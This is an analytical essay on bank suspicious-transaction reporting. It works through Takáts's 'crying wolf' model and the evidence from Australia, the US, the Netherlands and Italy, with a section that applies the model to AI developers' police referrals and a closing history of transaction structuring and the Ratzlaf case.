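Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, so α = 0.01, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.108. Let monitoring cost 4 and a report cost 1, in any unit of money.

| Expected fine for a missed case | Cost of not monitoring | Cost of selective reporting | Cost of reporting everything | Bank's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
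| 300 | 3.00 | 4.41 | 5.00 | Not monitoring |
| 600 | 6.00 | 4.71 | 5.00 | Selective reporting |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 5.11 | 5.00 | Reporting everything |

With a fine of 300, the bank would rather risk the fine than pay for monitoring. At 600, monitoring is worth its cost, but the bank doesn't report low signals because the chance that one of them is laundering is too small to justify a report. At 1,000, even that small chance justifies a report, so the bank reports regardless of the signal.

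The table simplifies the model by treating X as given. In the full model, the government investigates unreported transactions harder when the bank is not monitoring, because there are no reports to guide its investigations. As a result, for some fines between the low and middling ranges, no combination of fixed choices is stable.

When the bank reports selectively, a reported transaction has an 8.3% chance of being laundering (0.009/0.108), and an unreported one has a chance of about 0.1%. The government investigates the first about 74 times as hard as the second. When the bank reports everything, legitimate customers and launderers are equally certain to be reported. By Bayes' rule, a report then leaves the government's estimate of the probability of laundering at 1%, the same as when the bank does not monitor and no reports arrive.

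The government therefore makes the same effort in both situations and prosecutes the same number of launderers. With these numbers, selective reporting would produce about 7.5 times as many prosecutions as either. Reporting everything is the worst outcome because the bank also spends 5 on monitoring and paperwork that help nobody. As fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they began. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax economics that shows very high tax rates bringing in less revenue.

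### When selective reporting is possible

A fine that produces selective reporting has to meet two conditions. It must be low enough that a bank with a low signal prefers to say nothing. After a low signal, the probability of laundering is α(1 − δ)/(1 − p), and the expected fine at that probability must not exceed the cost of a report:

X ≤ c(1 − p) / (α(1 − δ))

The fine must also be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Setting the cost of selective reporting at or below the cost of not monitoring gives:

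X ≥ (m + pc) / (αδ)

Some fine can satisfy both conditions only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. Multiplying out, this requires m(1 − δ) ≤ (δ − p)c. Since δ − p equals (1 − α)(2δ − 1), the condition becomes:

m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c / (1 − δ)

In the example, a workable band of fines exists only if m is at most 0.99 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 7.92 times c. With m = 4 and c = 1, the band runs from an expected fine of about 456 to one of 892. If c falls to 0.2 and m stays at 4, m exceeds its limit of 1.58. The lower limit on the expected fine is then 447 and the upper limit 178, so no fine meets both conditions. The bank does not monitor when the expected fine is below 420 and reports everything when it is above that.

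Only the cost of reporting discourages the bank from sending weak reports. When reports are nearly free, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor transactions will also make it report all of them.

The base rate hardly affects this condition, because 1 − α is close to 1 whenever the crime is rare. The quality of the signal matters far more. At δ = 0.7 the limit falls from 7.92c to 1.32c, so it is much harder to get a bank with a poor detection system to report selectively.

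### What happens when reports become cheap

Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably lower the cost of reporting and that floods could follow. A flood can start before the workable band disappears. If the expected fine stays at 600, the bank in the example begins to report everything once c drops below about 0.67. A smaller fine would still work at that point, but the government would have to notice the problem and lower the fine.

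Software that writes reports may also make monitoring cheaper. If m and c both fell to a fifth, their ratio would be unchanged and the band would still exist. But its limits would also fall to a fifth, to about 91 and 178, so the old expected fine of 600 would be far too high. Better detection would help more. With c at 0.2 and m still at 4, the band returns if the signal's error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

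The example's ratio of 4 to 1 is probably too pessimistic for US banks. The Bank Policy Institute's surveys imply about 21 hours of work and 25 alerts per suspicious activity report. If filing takes two of those hours, the rest comes to about 47 minutes per alert. Treating each alert as one of the model's transactions makes m about 0.4c, well below the limit of 7.92c. The band would disappear only if filing time fell below about six minutes while review time stayed the same. A language model with access to the case file could conceivably make filing that fast. This calculation is rough because the surveys cover different years and the values of α and δ are still invented.

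Language models also weaken Takáts's assumption, reasonable in 2006, that a bank must examine a transaction before it can fill in the form. If software could draft a passable report on an unexamined transaction, the bank could report everything for c alone and save m. By the same steps, the condition tightens to m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c, or 0.792c in the example, a tenth of the old limit. On the rough US figures above, m would still be about half of that limit, but selective reporting would become impossible once filing time fell to about an hour, rather than six minutes.

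### AUSTRAC's warning to Australian banks

Australia offers an early test. Its banks send suspicious matter reports, the equivalent of SARs, to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit and the regulator that enforces the reporting rules. In December 2025 AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports, and warned that banks might be filing in bulk just to avoid penalties. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*, AUSTRAC officials had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI, and had reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Banks had adopted large language models mainly over the previous two years, to cut costs.

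The model predicts a flood when reports take little effort to produce and those filing them fear penalties. It is less clear whether one had arrived. AUSTRAC (2025) received 452,951 suspicious matter reports in the year to June 2025, 19% more than the year before, but that count does not separate reports drafted by language models from the rest. Miller said only that AUSTRAC would need to assess the matter "if" banks were using AI just to raise volume. The warning shows that the regulator considered the mechanism plausible enough to act on, but not that it had happened.

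Later totals will not settle the matter either. From July 2026 lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others also have to report, which AUSTRAC expects to increase the number of reports. In the same month AUSTRAC introduced shorter forms that require less information, which lowers c for everyone, including businesses that do not use AI. A better test would measure whether the same bank reported a larger share of its alerts after it adopted a language model than before, and whether AUSTRAC used a smaller share of those reports.

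AUSTRAC has meanwhile been demanding more reports from other businesses. In April 2026 AUSTRAC complained that 98% of wealth managers had not filed a single report in 2025. AUSTRAC's *Our regulatory priorities 2026-27* describes a year of pressure on businesses that reported less than expected, after which reports rose by 77% among payment platforms and by 37% among mutual banks. This can look inconsistent with a warning about floods, but it fits the model quite well. A wealth manager who thinks a fine unlikely is in the first row of the table, and a large bank that fears one is in the third. (Some of the silent firms may simply have few suspicious customers. Many foreign bank branches told AUSTRAC something similar about themselves, and the agency did not accept it.)

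The reported reprimand is a mild penalty for sending poor reports. US banks face no such penalty. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler in *More SARs, not better ones* that AI agents would produce more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones, because a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. This is a forecast, but Richards knows how the largest filers make decisions, and those few banks largely determine the US total.

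AUSTRAC has since tried to improve the quality of reports without discouraging them altogether. AUSTRAC's *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in February, records an offer to ministers to reduce the reports that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". Its plans for 2026–27 include help for persistently poor reporters and better feedback. Batt, in *Law Enforcement Joint Committee Report*, told the Australian parliament that AUSTRAC gets about half a million reports a year but lacks ready access to the criminal intelligence databases that would help it decide which to pass on. Access would lower the cost of each investigation, but it would not stop banks from over-reporting, because that cost does not appear in the condition for selective reporting.

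### The evidence from the United States

Takáts tested the model on US data from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply on every measure he found. Criminal fines and restitution for money laundering grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. SARs from banks and similar institutions increased by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined, and did not recover as reporting accelerated.

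Fewer prosecutions could also mean there was less laundering to prosecute. Takáts therefore cites estimates that criminal earnings fell from 2.8% of US GDP in 1995 to 2.3% in 2000, while tax evasion rose from 5.2% to 5.6%. The total was almost unchanged, but the estimates are too crude to rule out a modest fall. He partly concedes this when he notes that nobody can measure a secret activity precisely.

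The timing is a bigger problem. Prosecutions began to fall after 1999, but FinCEN did not issue its first such fines until 2002. The penalties that most alarmed banks, against Riggs and AmSouth, came in 2004, after the prosecution data end. The sixfold rise starts early enough to fit this decline, but it includes fines on individuals and on companies other than banks, so it is a poor measure of what a bank's compliance officer feared.

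The prosecution figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, and they include cases that had nothing to do with a bank's report. Investigators may have been busy with terrorism cases after September 2001, or prosecutors may have preferred other charges. About eight yearly figures from one country, with no comparison group, are not enough to distinguish these explanations from crying wolf. Takáts claims only that the figures are consistent with the model.

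US banks have also not come close to the extreme outcome. In 2017 they filed one SAR for every 25 alerts, so they were still discarding most of what their software flagged. The realistic worry is that reports become gradually less informative as banks add weaker ones. Tougher enforcement does not necessarily cause this. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that the increase in reports caused by inspections in Italy was not limited to low-quality ones.

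The model also leaves out database searches. In the model, a report can only prompt an investigation of the transaction it describes, so the model cannot account for the help that even a weak report can give investigators who already have a suspect.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts's first remedy is to reduce fines until they fall within the workable band. He also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors would promise not to fine banks that report well. In 2026, US regulators proposed changes to supervision in the same spirit.

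More strangely, the model implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when more is at stake, so it is more likely to discover a missed case, which raises the expected fine even if the nominal fine stays the same. On this view, the higher penalties after the USA PATRIOT Act were an understandable mistake. The argument is sound within the model, but it would be hard to defend in public after a terrorist attack whose funding a bank had failed to report.

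In practice, no regulator knows where the band is, because it depends on the bank's costs and the quality of its signals, which differ between banks. Takáts argues that an uncertain government should err towards low fines, because a bank that does not monitor costs less than one that reports everything and provides just as much information. But this assumes that the amount of laundering is fixed. If launderers learned that banks had stopped looking, α would surely rise. The model also assumes that banks are honest informants. Large fines make more sense for a bank that deliberately ignores criminal customers for profit, since it is more like an accomplice.

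When c is so low that no fine works, cutting fines only moves the bank from reporting everything to not monitoring. Takáts's second remedy, a fee for each report, deals with this case. In the example with c = 0.2, a fee of about 0.31 just restores the band if the government also sets the expected fine at about 450. If the expected fine stays at 600, the fee has to be about 0.48. The economic argument for the fee is that each weak report makes all the others less informative, a harm that the bank now ignores. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks paid for reporting too much without being poorer on average.

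A flat fee has obvious drawbacks:

- It discourages good reports as well as weak ones, and may push a business that already reports too little into not monitoring at all.
- Banks could put several customers into one report to save money, which would make reports harder to use.
- Few politicians would want to explain why a bank had to pay to tell the police about a suspected terrorist.

Refunding the fee when a report proves useful would answer the first objection. But the government would need to record which reports were useful, and US agencies mostly don't. It would also have to refund the fees for reports that became useful years later. A reprimand for consistently poor reports, as in Australia, seems more practical, since the regulator can judge quality when each report arrives.

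### From banks to AI developers

An AI developer resembles the bank in Takáts's model in three important ways. It has to monitor all its users to find a few dangerous ones, it is never certain what a user intends, and the public is far more likely to learn of a threat the developer failed to report than of a needless police referral. Other parts of the model fit AI developers less well.

The first difference is that nobody sets the penalty F where no law requires a referral. A developer that misses a warning mainly risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the likelihood of either depends on the kind of harm. A missed warning is likely to come out after a mass killing, but investigators may never trace a fraud to the chatbot used to plan it. The expected penalty could therefore be too high for violence and too low for fraud, leading the same company to over-report violence and under-report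 fraud. OpenAI's decision to change its referral threshold after the Tumbler Ridge killings is at least compatible with this. A government could lower the penalty by limiting lawsuits, but it couldn't do much about bad publicity.

Reporting costs are also harder to judge. Sending a conversation to the police takes little work, which suggests a low c. But users may leave a service they expect to report them, and losing them would work rather like Takáts's fee. This loss would restrain the developer only to the extent that users heard about referrals.

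The assumption that reports carry almost no information looks much weaker for AI. A developer can attach the whole conversation, and the police can then judge the threat. If they could read everything, a needless report would waste time but wouldn't hide the serious ones. Takáts's assumption is too strong even for banks. In *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), AUSTRAC asks for names, dates, amounts and a reason for suspicion, and one of its model reports comes with a spreadsheet of the customer's trades. But attachments help only if someone has time to read them. A police force with thousands of transcripts and a few officers would have to rely only on the fact that the company had sent them, unless it used its own software to sort them.

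Saved conversations could also change what the authorities punish. In the model, nobody can check the bank's signal later, so the fine has to depend on the outcome. A developer can keep the conversation, the classifier's score and the reviewer's notes, and an outsider could use them to assess whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If penalties depended on that assessment, a company that had decided carefully would have less reason to report a doubtful case just to be safe. Hindsight would still bias the assessment, because a vague remark looks much more sinister once its author has killed someone.

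A developer can block a user as well as report them. Real banks can also close accounts, but Takáts's model leaves this out. Blocking may be enough when the harm depends on the AI model's help, as with someone who needs it to write malicious software, although that person may find another AI model. It does little to stop someone who already has a gun. Because a ban does the company little harm, fear of blame could lead it to ban many users by mistake instead of sending too many reports, and the burden would then fall on users rather than the police.

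Takáts also assumes that a bank pays the same fine whether it ignored a warning or never looked. This is doubtful for AI developers. Much of the anger over Tumbler Ridge arose only because OpenAI had noticed the account, and a company that monitored nothing would have had no record to disclose. Suppose that the penalty for a missed case is half as large when the company did not look. With the original numbers (m = 4, c = 1), selective reporting costs less than not monitoring only when the full expected penalty exceeds about 1,027, but reporting everything costs less than selective reporting once that penalty exceeds 892. The workable band disappears even though the cost of a report has not changed, and as the penalty rose, the company would go straight from not monitoring to reporting everything. Penalising a failure to monitor as heavily as a failure to report would restore the band.

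## Bank reporting in the Netherlands and Italy

The crying wolf model predicts that banks afraid of large fines will send more reports, and that the average report will be less useful. Studies of two countries found otherwise. In the Netherlands, reports from outside the money-transfer business fell by half between 2005 and 2007 while convictions for money laundering rose, though this success did not last. In Italy, inspections in 2012 and 2013 led banks to report more, but the quality of the reports did not fall. Neither result comes from an experiment, so both could have other causes.

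### The Dutch two-stage system

Banks in most EU countries report transactions they find suspicious. Dutch banks must report those that are merely "unusual", and the country's financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious and passes only those to the police, tax investigators and intelligence services. The lower threshold lets banks investigate less deeply but leaves more work for the unit, according to *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer).

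A transaction can count as unusual because it crosses a fixed threshold, such as €15,000 for a credit card payment, or because the firm has reason to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The Dutch call the first kind of test an objective indicator and the second the subjective indicator. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) puts the split at 60% objective and 40% subjective. Both kinds of report go into the same database, whereas US banks file CTRs and SARs separately.

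The intelligence unit can judge some cases better than a bank because it has more information. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) give the example of a grandmother who spends €20,000 in cash from under her pillow on a car for her grandson, which is unusual but not suspicious. The unit can compare a report with police files, tax records, the company register and social security data, so it may notice that someone who buys jewels has almost no income. Combining these records reduces privacy, and few countries let an agency combine so much information about people whom nobody has accused of a crime.

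### Fewer reports and more convictions

Dutch firms used to report mainly by fixed rules. In 2005 the authorities introduced a new list of indicators that relied more on the firms' judgement, as part of a European move towards "risk-based" regulation. The United States had made a similar move in 1996 with SARs. Unger and van Waarden compared the results.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
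| Reports per million inhabitants | 3,102 in 2005; 1,532 in 2007 (without money transfers) | 2,152 in 2007 (SARs) |
| Money-laundering convictions per million inhabitants a year | About 15 | About 3 (federal courts) |
| Penalties for failing to report | At most €150,000 | Up to $80 million in the cases cited |
| Lawyers per 100,000 inhabitants | 84 | 373 |

Unger and van Waarden explain the difference by Dutch and American legal cultures. Dutch officials had written the new indicators with the banking association and other trade bodies, and inspectors preferred advice to punishment. Prosecutors received 371 cases of non-reporting and similar offences between 2002 and 2007, and in three-quarters of them they simply set a fine of between €175 and €11,250. Dutch courts also awarded low damages, so few people sued. American firms faced harsh penalties and unpredictable lawsuits, which gave them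 good reason to report anything doubtful. On this account, the United States could not fix the problem just by lowering its fines, because severe punishment is part of how its legal system works.

The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that judgement-based rules or a gentle legal culture caused the fall in reports. The new list also raised a reporting threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut their reports under any legal culture. The fall also appears only when money transfers are left out. With them included, total reports rose from 172,873 to 214,040 in 2007, largely because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the reporting duty. Leaving out newly covered firms is reasonable in a study of how existing firms behaved, but money transfers made up 88% of the reports that the intelligence unit had to handle, and the unit judged 22% of those transfers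 suspicious, slightly more than the 19% for all other reports.

The conviction figures are even weaker evidence. Dutch convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, but money laundering became a separate offence in the Dutch penal code only in 2001. Prosecutors were probably still learning to use it, so convictions might well have risen even if banks had reported nothing new. Nobody traced the convictions to particular reports. The figure of 15 a year also seems to come from dividing the convictions of 2002–2007 by five years. Dividing by six gives about 12, still about four times the US rate.

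The study's best result is for the banks alone, which sent only 5,900 reports in 2007. The intelligence unit judged 48% of the reported transactions suspicious. A bank that expected at most a small fine could safely report only what looked bad, and Dutch banks seem to have done so.

### After the ING and ABN AMRO settlements

Dutch penalties later rose. In 2018 the bank ING paid €775 million to settle a case with prosecutors, who had accused it of letting money laundering go on for years (Dutch News, *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously*, 2018). That was more than 5,000 times the old maximum fine for failing to report. ABN AMRO settled for hundreds of millions of euros in 2021. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank and banking supervisor, also put many banks into long programmes to repair their controls by set deadlines.

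Banks' reports more than doubled from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024. The longer comparison is starker:

| | 2007 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from all firms | 214,040 | 2,334,167 | 3,055,362 |
| Judged suspicious | 45,656 (21%) | 180,578 (8%) | 92,043 (3%) |
| Reports from banks | 5,900 | 672,085 | 630,461 |
| Judged suspicious | 2,848 (48%) | 122,744 (18%) | 58,013 (9%) |

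Banks no longer show their early restraint and now report over a hundred times as many transactions as in 2007. The intelligence unit judges a much smaller share of them suspicious, but the number it judges suspicious is still about 20 times the 2007 figure, so some of the additional reports are useful.

The increase could serve as a test of the two explanations for the low Dutch numbers. If legal culture takes decades or centuries to change, as Unger and van Waarden argue, it can hardly explain such a large increase in 18 years. Penalties changed much faster. In Takáts's model, a low bar for reporting also means that banks spend little on each report, and when that cost is low, they hold back weak reports only if the expected fine is small. The two-stage design may therefore have depended on low fines from the beginning.

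But the timing does not prove that the settlements caused the increase. Online fraud has grown, and the reporting rules have changed several times since 2007. Banks also count differently, so a fraud made up of 100 payments may lead to one report from one bank and 100 from another. FIU-the Netherlands notes that banks increasingly report fraud payment by payment. The Algemene Rekenkamer links the rise after 2020 partly to the remediation programmes, which seems right, but it did not investigate the banks themselves.

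Credit card companies provide a more direct example of how a supervisor can produce a flood of reports. DNB instructed them to report every form of fraud, if necessary going back over earlier years. Their reports rose 39-fold, from 10,771 in 2023 to 421,189 in 2024, while the number of their transactions that the intelligence unit judged suspicious rose by only about 60%, from 1,027 to 1,659. This is still a before-and-after comparison, but the change was so sudden and its cause so well documented that other explanations are unlikely. The companies were following an explicit order, so this wasn't defensive reporting in the usual sense.

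### Three million reports and 114 staff

The second stage only works if somebody reads the reports. At the end of 2025 the intelligence unit had 114 staff of its own, including managers and support workers. Banks alone sent it about 5,500 reports for each of those employees that year, or roughly 25 every working day. The banks covered by the audit had about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering in 2024, so most of the money went into producing reports and very little into judging them.

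The audit office found that the unit does not know which reports nobody has looked at, and that neither the unit nor DNB examined the quality of banks' reports in practice, although it varied greatly between banks. This makes it hard to explain why the number of banks' reports judged suspicious fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, while the total number of their reports fell by 6%. Banks may have become much worse at choosing what to report, but it is at least as likely that the unit examined fewer cases, since experienced investigators had left and others were busy training new colleagues and testing software. The unit adds that its output always fluctuates.

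About half of the transactions judged suspicious in 2025 came from matching the database against people who were already suspects, and another 8% came from requests by investigators. A report can therefore be judged suspicious because its subject came under suspicion for something else, perhaps long after the bank sent the report. The unit says that such matches, like searches of the US database, regularly uncover accounts or business partners that detectives did not know about. But the share judged suspicious measures how often investigators found a use for a report, and only indirectly how good the bank's judgement was.

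The 2025 figures suggest that judgement matters. Subjective reports made up 40% of all reports but about 87% of suspicious transactions. By that measure, a report based on someone's suspicion was about ten times as likely to end up in a case file as one based on a threshold. Part of the gap arises because payment companies send huge numbers of threshold reports, and 90% of the transactions they reported had no link to the Netherlands. An example is a German customer's purchase from an Italian web shop through a Dutch payment firm. Dutch police would have little use for these reports, however well the firm had chosen them. The unit forwards them to its counterparts abroad, which may use some of them.

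### Mosques, migrant churches and blanket checks

The banks' caution has also caused problems for customers. The audit office studied politicians and other prominent people, religious institutions, and restaurants and cafés. Most restaurant and café owners reported no great trouble. Religious institutions and prominent people were more affected, and mosques and migrant churches had far more difficulty with bank checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. The office saw indications of discrimination. It could not find out how many reports banks had filed on these groups or how often investigators had established money laundering, so it is unclear whether a higher risk justified the checks.

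DNB has been asking for a change of course since 2022. In *Van herstel naar balans* ("From recovery to balance"), it noted the steep rise in bank reports and hoped for a system in which fear of making mistakes would not dominate. The finance and justice ministers have called the current approach excessive, and a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) set out plans to reduce the burden on honest customers and raise barriers for criminals. The audit office found little sign of the new course in DNB's supervision up to 2024. DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus* (2026) includes a survey of whether firms apply the law proportionately and a follow-up study of discrimination by banks.

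Banks still have reason to be nervous. In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for gaps in its monitoring of some high-risk customers in 2023 and 2024. DNB called the shortcomings structural but illustrated them with five customer files, according to WealthBriefing's *Compliance Corner* (2026). A compliance officer who reads that decision may well conclude that five bad files are enough to bring a fine, even if DNB didn't mean that.

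The low Dutch threshold for reporting will end in July 2027, when new European rules will require banks to report suspicious transactions, as elsewhere in the EU. Banks will then have to investigate more before they report, which ought to discourage the weakest reports. But US banks already work under a suspicion test, and the number of their reports has still grown.

### Inspections of Italian banks

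Italy also has an intelligence unit between the banks and the police, but it receives far fewer reports. Italian banks report suspicious transactions separately from their data on large transactions, which they submit monthly in anonymous, aggregated form. The unit rates the risk of each suspicious transaction report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' opinion. It received roughly 65,000 reports a year in 2012 and 2013 and had 121 employees in 2012, or about 540 reports per employee. The Dutch unit now receives ten times as many per employee from banks alone.

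Gara and colleagues used these ratings to study the quality of reports as well as their number. They followed 736 banks quarter by quarter through 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

A simple comparison of inspected and other banks would be misleading, because inspectors tend to visit larger banks, which file more reports anyway. The study therefore used a difference-in-differences method:

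1. Measure how much an inspected bank's reports change from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after it.
2. Measure the change over the same quarters at banks that were not inspected.
3. Subtract the second change from the first, so that anything affecting all banks equally drops out.

The preferred version gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type and earlier reporting. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the inspections. They followed similar trends in the year before, which supports this assumption but cannot prove it.

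| Effect of an inspection (preferred version) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All reports, per bank and quarter | +3.6 (about 18%) |
| Reports that the intelligence unit rated 3–5 | +1.7 |
| Reports that the unit rated 0–2 | +1.6 |
| Share of reports that the unit rated 3–5 | +3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Share of reports that the bank itself rated high-risk | +7 percentage points |

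If inspections had mainly produced defensive reports, the share of highly rated ones should have fallen. The published figures imply a plausible range of about −2 to +9 percentage points for the change in that share, so a large fall is unlikely. The non-significant result alone would not show this, because the study could have been too small to detect a fall. The range is fairly strong evidence that the additional reports were about as good as the earlier ones, at least in the unit's opinion.

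The estimate of 18% is an average that describes few banks. Half of the quarterly figures were two reports or fewer, and larger banks reacted much more strongly. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action. Other inspections had an effect of about one report per quarter, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gara and colleagues conclude that banks change their behaviour because of the disciplinary action. That is plausible, but supervisors presumably act against the banks with the most unreported cases, and those banks would have had the most to add after any inspection. Some of the increase may also have been a backlog of old cases that inspectors had found, and that part would fade.

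The larger problem with treating the result as causal is that supervisors chose which banks to inspect. If they chose banks where they expected trouble, those banks might have been about to report more anyway. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, the two institutions that carry out the inspections, and the unit's analysts helped set the ratings used to measure quality. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a study by outsiders who did not know which banks had been inspected would be more convincing. I still trust this study more than the Dutch–American comparison, because it compares hundreds of banks under the same law.

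The result is consistent with the crying wolf model, in which fines improve reporting until they become excessive. Banks that supervisors had to discipline for poor compliance probably monitored too little to begin with. The study shows that moderate pressure on such banks can improve reporting, but we can't infer from it what a penalty as large as ING's would have done.

The last row of the table bears on the American Bankers Association's proposal to let US banks mark their most important SARs. Italian banks already rate the risk of every report they send. After an inspection, they rated a larger share as high-risk, but the intelligence unit's own ratings did not clearly improve. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding worse cases, or may have wanted to look more diligent. Either way, a bank's own marks seem to be least reliable just after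 a supervisor has criticised it.

### Do Italian bankers cry wolf?

A later study of Italy was more pessimistic. The country had given banks more room for judgement in 2009, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, asked whether this had made the banks' reports more accurate. They model each report as a test in which the bank weighs the evidence against a customer and reports if it exceeds a threshold. In this model, the threshold that best deters crime is not necessarily the one that produces the fewest errors.

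The study used data on Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012. Reports increased relative to the volume of banking, from which the researchers infer that banks had lowered their threshold. They then looked at how many reports the intelligence unit dismissed:

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, as a share of reports analysed | 7.5% | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
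| Received but not analysed, as a share of reports from financial firms | 7.7% | 12.4% | 27.9% | 37.4% | 7.5% |

On this evidence, the researchers conclude that Italian bankers probably do cry wolf. They attribute the later improvement to a new computer system and additional staff at the intelligence unit. This is a good explanation of why the backlog of unread reports vanished in 2012, but a weaker one of why the unit dismissed a smaller share of the reports it analysed, since a faster system should clear bad reports as well as good ones. That share may have fallen because banks needed a year or two to learn the new rules.

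The regressions add little evidence. Nobody can observe a bank's threshold, so the study estimates it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes in a province. The finding that reports rise when this measure falls is therefore nearly circular. The paper also describes the link between the threshold and money laundering as negative, but the published coefficient is positive. By the paper's reasoning, a positive coefficient would put banks' thresholds in a different range. The estimate of missed launderers comes entirely from the model. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate the threshold's causal effect on money laundering.

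The two Italian studies are compatible. One covers a 2009 rule change for all banks, and the other covers inspections of particular banks three or four years later, when the unit was dismissing few reports. A wave of weak reports after the rule change, followed by better ones, would fit both. The inspection study deserves more weight because it has a comparison group and a rating for each report.

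### Searches that start from a suspect

Investigators can also help avoid a flood by telling banks whom or what to look for. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, US investigators can send the names of suspects through FinCEN to thousands of financial institutions, which must search their records and normally have two weeks to answer. In Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, founded in 2015, investigators and bank staff discuss current cases, and the banks then look for related accounts.

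The advantage follows from Bayes' rule. In the crying wolf example, where 1% of transactions were laundering, about 8% of the alerts from a signal with 90% accuracy were real. If investigators instead supplied a list on which 20% of the names belonged to launderers, about 69% of the same signal's alerts would be real, without any improvement to the bank's software.

The Netherlands has several partnerships of this kind. In the Fintell Alliance, analysts from six banks work with the intelligence unit at a single location. In the Thalys project, the unit, ING, tax investigators and the Rotterdam port police looked for payments that might indicate corruption or drug smuggling in the port. Similar projects followed at Schiphol airport and other ports. FIU-the Netherlands counts 89 case files from these projects, which led to various criminal investigations. In one case, a company dismissed an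 employee after talking to investigators. Dismissal is quicker than a trial but gives a wrongly suspected employee fewer safeguards.

Nobody has shown how many of these cases detectives would have found anyway, although the results look good beside three million ordinary reports. Britain's National Crime Agency also publishes counts of arrests and seizures linked to its taskforce without a comparison group. Partners choose promising cases, which partly explains a high success rate. A fair test would be to send the banks a random half of a list of similar cases and compare the outcomes of the two halves.

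In 2020, five Dutch banks began a broader kind of cooperation by founding Transactie Monitoring Nederland, which searched their combined payments for patterns that no single bank could see. In 2024 they decided to wind it down in that form because new European rules leave much less room for such sharing, so the closure is not evidence that the method failed. But the venture searched the payments of customers in general. Unlike a search for named suspects, it therefore faced a low base rate and needed far more data about innocent people.

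Banks still have to choose their own cases to find criminals whom nobody suspects yet, because a search that starts from a suspect cannot find them. Dutch banks have little more to guide them in this than American ones. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that they get only limited feedback from the intelligence unit. Giving more takes a lot of work. In 2025 the unit gave banks feedback on the quality of their data about payment fraud, which took so much effort that it postponed much of the analysis of those reports to 2026. A change the unit made, also in 2025, may provide feedback with less effort. Investigators now receive an automatic notice when a file of suspicious transactions matches one of their cases, and the unit can see more clearly how they use the file.

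## Splitting transactions and other ways of evading monitoring

A fixed threshold makes it clear to bank clerks when to file a report, but it also lets criminals avoid one by staying below it. By the mid-1980s, launderers were routinely splitting sums above the $10,000 reporting threshold into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring or smurfing. Several federal appeal courts did not treat it as a crime, so Congress created a specific offence in October 1986, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* explains.

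FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) defines the offence of structuring to include cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the customer's purpose is to prevent a currency transaction report. Whether a deposit is criminal therefore depends on why the customer made it, which the bank usually does not know.

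### Waldemar Ratzlaf's gambling debt

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque. They lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for $9,500 each. When staff at one bank told him that buying two at once would require a report, he cancelled the purchase. A jury convicted him of structuring the transactions to avoid reports.

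In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the money was illegal. Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion noted that people with no other crime to hide might do the same. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that anyone who splits a payment to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates such payments, so a claim of innocent ignorance is hard to believe.

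In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks inform their customers about the offence, which could have made ignorance of it much rarer, but withdrew the plan a year later.

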